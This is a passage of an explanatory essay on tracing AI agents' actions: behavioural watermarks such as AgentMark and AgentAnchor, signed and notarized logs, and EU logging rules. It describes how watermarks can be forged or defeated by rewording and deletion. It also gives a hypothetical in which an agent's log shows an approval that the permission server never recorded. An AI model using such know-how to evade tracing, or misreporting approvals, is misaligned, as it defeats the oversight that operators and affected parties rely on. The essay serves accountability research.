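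Such a mark would also let others link a person's texts. If every text Piotr's agent wrote contained the same number, anyone with the detector could connect his complaint to the landlord with an anonymous post about his employer. A registry that gave the agent a different pseudonym for each website would lose much of its value if the agent's text identified it. For most purposes, a signed identifier attached to the message seems better, because the recipient can check it at once and Piotr's agent can leave it off an anonymous post.

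## Watermarks in what an agent does

A website that receives only clicks and purchases from an agent has no text to check for a watermark. If an agent searches an online shop, opens four product pages and buys a camera, the shop receives a few requests, while the text the model wrote to plan them stays with the provider. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 29 commercial agent platforms, 24 of which showed outsiders only the agent's final actions.

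A behavioural watermark is a pattern in an agent's actions. A secret key influences which of several reasonable next steps the agent takes, much as a text watermark influences word choice. However, an agent makes far fewer choices than a page has words.

### Hiding a number in a series of choices

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentMark*, describe a way to write an identifier into an agent's choices without making any option more or less likely overall. Suppose Leila's company supplies a shopping agent that is looking for a camera. At one step the agent could open a product page, change its search or read reviews. AgentMark requires the agent to give each option a probability, say 50%, 30% and 20%. The software then sorts the options into overlapping groups:

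| Group | Chance of drawing the group | Identifier bits it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Open a page | 20% | 0 |
| Open a page, change the search | 20% | 1 |
| Open a page, change the search, read reviews | 60% | 1 or 2 |

The software calculates a random-looking number from a secret key and the context of the step, such as its position in the task and what the agent has just seen. It uses that number to choose the group, then uses the next bits of the identifier, which it has already scrambled with the key, to choose an option within the group. In the second group, for example, a 0 might mean "open a page" and a 1 "change the search".

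The agent still opens a page half the time: 20% from the first group, 10% from the second (half of its 20%), and 20% from the third (a third of its 60%). Without the key, nobody can distinguish its choices from ordinary random ones. A verifier with the key rebuilds the groups from the log and works out which bits each choice represents.

Logs often have gaps, so AgentMark spreads the identifier over many steps. Each marked bit is a clue about one or more bits of the identifier. Suppose the identifier is 101. One step might reveal that the first and third bits add up to an even number, another that the second and third add up to an odd number, and another that the first is 1. The third bit must then be 1 and the second 0. If the log is missing one of these steps, a different clue from a later step can make up for it.

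### How many steps an identifier needs

A choice can carry information only if the agent might have chosen differently. The most that a step can carry on average, without changing the probabilities, is its entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each option. For Leila's agent, this is (0.5 × 1) + (0.3 × 1.74) + (0.2 × 2.32), or about 1.49 bits. A 32-bit identifier, long enough for about four billion agents, therefore needs at least 22 such steps. If the agent is 95% sure of one option and gives the other 5%, a step carries at most 0.29 bits, and the identifier needs 112 steps.

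AgentMark's groups don't reach this limit:

| Probabilities | Limit per step | Steps for 32 bits at the limit | AgentMark per step | Steps for 32 bits with AgentMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 1.49 bits | 22 | 1.1 bits | 30 |
| 95%, 5% | 0.29 bits | 112 | 0.1 bits | 320 |

The gap is widest for predictable steps. When two options have probabilities of 95% and 5%, the software draws the group containing both only 10% of the time, and the step carries no watermark data the other 90% of the time.

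These counts are also too low to protect against false alarms. AgentMark accepts a log as marked if all its clues are consistent with one another. In simulations with a 128-bit identifier, random choices passed this test 61% of the time when there were exactly as many clues as identifier bits. With eight extra clues, they passed 0.4% of the time, and with 14 or more they never passed in 1,000 trials. Eight extra clues would raise the 30 steps in the table to 37.

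Few purchases take that many steps. If Leila's agent buys a camera in six steps with probabilities like those in the first row, its choices carry fewer than seven bits, enough to distinguish about 100 agents, ignoring false alarms. A verifier would have to combine several purchases, and would first need some other reason to think the same agent made them.

### What AgentMark does to performance

Huang and colleagues tested AgentMark on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and ToolBench, where agents choose among online tools. They compared it with an unmarked agent and with a simpler watermark that makes some choices more likely than others:

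| Test | Success, unmarked | Success, biased choices | Success, AgentMark | AgentMark bits per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores, standard set | 89.5% | 78.8% | 89.3% | 25.5 |
| Household chores, unfamiliar set | 96.8% | 94.5% | 97.5% | 28.4 |
| Online tools | 59.9% | 58.5% | 59.7% | 4.9 |

On the standard chores, the biased agent failed about twice as often as the unmarked one and needed 26 steps per successful task instead of 20. A slightly worse choice early in a long task can lead to several more poor choices later. AgentMark avoided this problem. With a second model, its success rate fell from 70.6% to 67.8% on the standard chores but rose slightly in the other two tests, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

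As the last column shows, an average household task can't hold a 32-bit identifier, and it would take about seven tool-use tasks to hold one. The experiment that randomly deleted steps from tool-use logs used an identifier of only eight bits, enough for 256 agents. AgentMark could still recover it as long as enough clues remained, and combining logs helped.

The method preserves the probabilities the agent states, which may not match what it would otherwise do. Asking for probabilities seems to have helped in these tests, since agents that weren't asked for them completed only 83.1% of the standard chores. But an agent that draws from its stated probabilities will sometimes choose a poor option. In the paper's example, a user asks to book a ticket and the rule selects "check-in", which the agent had given a 12% probability.

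AgentMark also needs an accurate record of what the agent saw. When Huang and colleagues reworded the descriptions in the log without changing their meaning, only 16.8% of the marked steps still gave the right bits. Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* that this experiment kept the key for each step fixed. In practice the key depends on the description, so rewording could leave even fewer steps that give the right bits.

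### Biased choices and patterns across steps

The simpler approach goes back to *Agent Guide* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in April 2025. The software uses the key and the round number to select some of the agent's possible behaviours, then makes those more likely. Huang, Yang and colleagues tested this in a simulated social network where an agent could like, bookmark, share, comment on, browse or download posts. The software favoured three of these six behaviours in each round.

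Over 50 rounds, an agent would make about 25 favoured choices by chance. The marked agents made 39 to 42, and the unmarked ones 25 to 30. All 12 marked runs passed the threshold and none of the 12 unmarked runs did, but 12 unmarked runs are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Detection also requires a strong bias. If six behaviours are equally likely, the minimum setting, which raises the probability of three of them by half, would produce only about 30 favoured choices. Huang and colleagues didn't measure task success or test the effect of removing steps.

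Agent Guide depends on the round number, so one missing log entry can make the detector check every later round against the wrong list. If round 10 is missing and the log doesn't keep the original numbers, the detector compares round 11 with the list for round 10, round 12 with the list for round 11, and so on.

The sequential method that An and colleagues published in May 2026 avoids this by using the agent's last three actions instead of the round number. If Leila's agent has just searched, opened a page and read reviews, the key might make "compare prices" more likely to come next, wherever those three actions occurred. A missing action disturbs at most four overlapping sequences. To guard against false alarms, the detector scores the same log with 1,000 random keys and checks whether the real key does better than almost all of them.

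An and colleagues tested three small models on household chores, online tools and a simulated social network. Their detector found the mark in all nine combinations of model and setting at a threshold that allows 1% false alarms, and it flagged none of the unmarked logs. Agent Guide, which they also tested, failed in all nine at the same threshold. When they deleted up to half the actions, their own method's detection rate declined gradually.

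These results need a lot of data, however. The reported scores imply that the tool-use test combined at least 386 usable actions. Each task had at most six steps, and the first three can't carry a mark, so a single task supplied at most three usable actions.

An and colleagues also say that the method preserves the agent's usefulness, but they give no figures for task success, and their software gives reason to doubt the claim. It raises every option's weight to at least 0.2 before adding the bias. If an agent gives one option 91% and nine others 1% each, the favourite's weight stays at 0.91 while the others now total 1.8, so the favourite's probability drops to 34% before the watermark has any effect. That might not matter in a simulated social network, where almost any action is acceptable, but it could be disastrous for an agent that makes payments.

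### Session numbers and forgery

A website that records many visits from Leila's agent might learn which actions the watermark makes more likely, without learning the key. It could then alter another agent's log so that the actions seem to come from Leila's. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Rahaman, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of forgery and proposes a defence called AgentAnchor.

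Their software combines the secret key with a public session number, which changes for each task, and with the general meaning of what the agent has recently seen. An attacker therefore can't use the actions it favours in one session to predict those it favours in the next. In one experiment, an attacker studied 200 marked logs and then altered 50 unmarked ones. Without session numbers, 41 of the forgeries passed as the owner's, compared with one when each session had a fresh number. When the keys were built from the same kind of information as AgentMark's, 17 passed, and 9 passed with keys like the sequential method's, though the experiment didn't test either complete system.

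The protection depends on never reusing a session number. When the attacker had already seen the sessions in question, 44 of 50 forgeries passed. The marketplace where the agent shops could issue and record the numbers, but the watermark would then work only if the marketplace cooperated.

With a threshold that allows one false alarm in 1,000, AgentAnchor detected its mark in 47 of 50 household tasks and identified the right owner, out of 256 possible, in 42. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it detected the mark in 17 of 30 tasks and identified the owner in 13. Shopping was harder partly because the agent writes its own search terms, and the method can mark a choice only when it has a complete list of the options. With tasks combined in groups of five, it identified the right owner for every group on both tests. None of the 80 unmarked logs caused a false alarm.

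Rahaman and colleagues do not claim that marked agents perform as well as unmarked ones. Their method limits how much the action probabilities can change at each step, but the limit is loose, and at marked steps an average of 38% of the probability shifted from some actions to others. The method added negligible computing time, about a hundredth of a second per step.

| Method | Marked logs detected | False alarms | Effect on task success | Missing steps |
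|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Guide | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 | No test | No test |
| AgentMark | Readable from complete logs with enough clues | 0.4% with eight extra clues, in simulations | Little or none | Tolerates random gaps if enough clues remain |
| Sequential method | 9 of 9 combinations | 0 of 9 | No figures | Gradual decline up to 50% missing |
| AgentAnchor | 47 of 50 household tasks, 17 of 30 shopping tasks | 0 of 80 | No claim | With 30% missing, 13 of 50 and 10 of 30 |

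The detection rates aren't directly comparable, because the methods use different thresholds and amounts of data. AgentMark has the best evidence on task success, and the sequential method works best when steps are missing. With 30% of steps missing, AgentAnchor couldn't identify the owner from any single household task, but it could from eight of ten groups of five tasks.

Renaming an action is a more serious problem than deleting it. If a log calls a tool "find_item" instead of "search", a key that uses the exact name no longer works. Ji and colleagues tested a version of the sequential method on five models, combining 20 tasks for each check. It found 81–93% of marked logs with 30% of the steps missing, but only 5–17% after the tools' names and descriptions were reworded. They propose treating tools with similar meanings as the same action, which raised detection on reworded logs to 49–66%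 but reduced it on untouched logs from 100% to 71–84%. *TRACE*, another design from 2026, uses one mark to withstand deletion and another to withstand rewording. It applies both to the agent's visible record and not to its private reasoning.

Even with the new version, an attacker could build sequences from steps copied from real marked logs, and 76–98% of these sequences passed. Ji and colleagues estimate that a 128-bit identifier would need at least 422 steps.

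A related technique protects training data. In *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories*, Meng, Gong and colleagues (2026) add harmless actions, such as checking that a new file exists, to example logs so that a model trained on those logs repeats the actions when it receives a secret phrase.

### Who can check the mark

A shop that sees only clicks can't check any of these watermarks by itself. The sequential method needs the least information, but it still requires the key, the actions and the options available at each step. AgentMark and AgentAnchor also need the probabilities the agent assigned to those options, which normally exist only in the provider's logs.

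Giving the shop the key would also let it forge the mark, as with ordinary text watermarks. Suppose Leila's company and a marketplace disagree about who placed an order for 200 cameras. If the marketplace has the key, it could fake a log from her agent. If only her company has the key, it could run the check privately and claim it found nothing. So both would have to trust a third party to hold the key and run the check.

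Behavioural watermarks work better when a company wants to claim an agent's actions than when it wants to deny them. A stated use of all these methods is protecting valuable agents or their data from copying. An owner who suspects copying has the key and a reason to use it, but an operator whose agent has caused damage has little reason to use theirs.

### Signed logs

A signed log is a simpler way to record what an agent did. After each action, the software writes an entry with the time, the action and a fingerprint of the previous entry, then signs it. If someone changes entry 16, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in entry 17. The log works even for a single click or when the agent is 100% certain of its next step, and it doesn't influence the agent's choices. As with signed web requests, outsiders can check the signatures but not forge them.

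The company that keeps the log has the signing key, so it could still rewrite the whole log and sign it again. To prevent this, the software can regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outsider. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that publishes these fingerprints on a blockchain, so that third parties don't have to trust the operator. The system is designed to add less than a millisecond per event, and it lets the operator reveal one event without revealing the others.

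Neither signatures nor fingerprints can show that the log is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, because a recorder can protect only the events that reach it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses a hypothetical law firm's agent as an example. The firm states that a person approves every external email. The agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" before one message went out, but the server that issues permissions has no record of an approval for it. If the server's records are complete, that email disproves the firm's statement, even if every signature in the agent's log is valid.

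To find actions that the agent never logged, an auditor needs a record from someone else, such as the mail server that delivered the messages. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign a receipt for it. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a log that outsiders can check for tampering. In the dispute over the 200 cameras, the marketplace would have signed a receipt when the order arrived, and Leila's company couldn't delete it. The marketplace could still refuse to issue receipts, and a receipt wouldn't show why the agent ordered so many cameras. But it would show whether the order arrived, and under whose authorisation, much more directly than a statistical test of the agent's clicks.

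### When a watermark still helps

A watermark is useful when someone has removed the signatures or the original log is gone. Suppose a server failure destroys the logs at Leila's company, including the only copies of the signatures, leaving only the marketplace's list of 400 actions from several visits. If the agent used the sequential method and the marketplace can reconstruct the options on each page, an independent party with the key might still detect the watermark. Detecting it would show that the actions probably came from an agent with that key, but not that every action on the list was genuine.

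AgentMark and AgentAnchor would help much less in this case, because the probabilities needed to read their marks would have disappeared with the logs. Both are more useful when a detailed copy of the log survives but the parties dispute whose agent produced it. If the copy still had a signature, the signature would settle that dispute more easily.

Watermarks seem more useful for investigating the attack on Hugging Face, because the company had thousands of recorded events but couldn't tell whose agents had caused them. If AI developers had marked all their agents' choices, including those of agents in testing, Hugging Face could have sent the events to each developer and asked it to run its detector. Unlike a registry, this wouldn't have required the agents to present an identifier. But an attacker's commands are mostly free text, and the existing methods only work when the agent chooses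 from a list of options. The developers would also have had to report a positive result honestly, and they could have searched their own logs for traffic to Hugging Face at least as easily.

### Laws and products

None of the papers on the four methods reports a commercial deployment. Their evidence comes from benchmarks and simulations. The watermarks that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have announced for their language models mark text.

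The marking laws in California, China and the EU don't require behavioural watermarks either, since they apply to generated content and not to clicks.

EU law takes the simpler route of requiring logs. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Zhao, this requirement will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular dispute, so a company could keep years of logs and still be unable to show who approved a given email.
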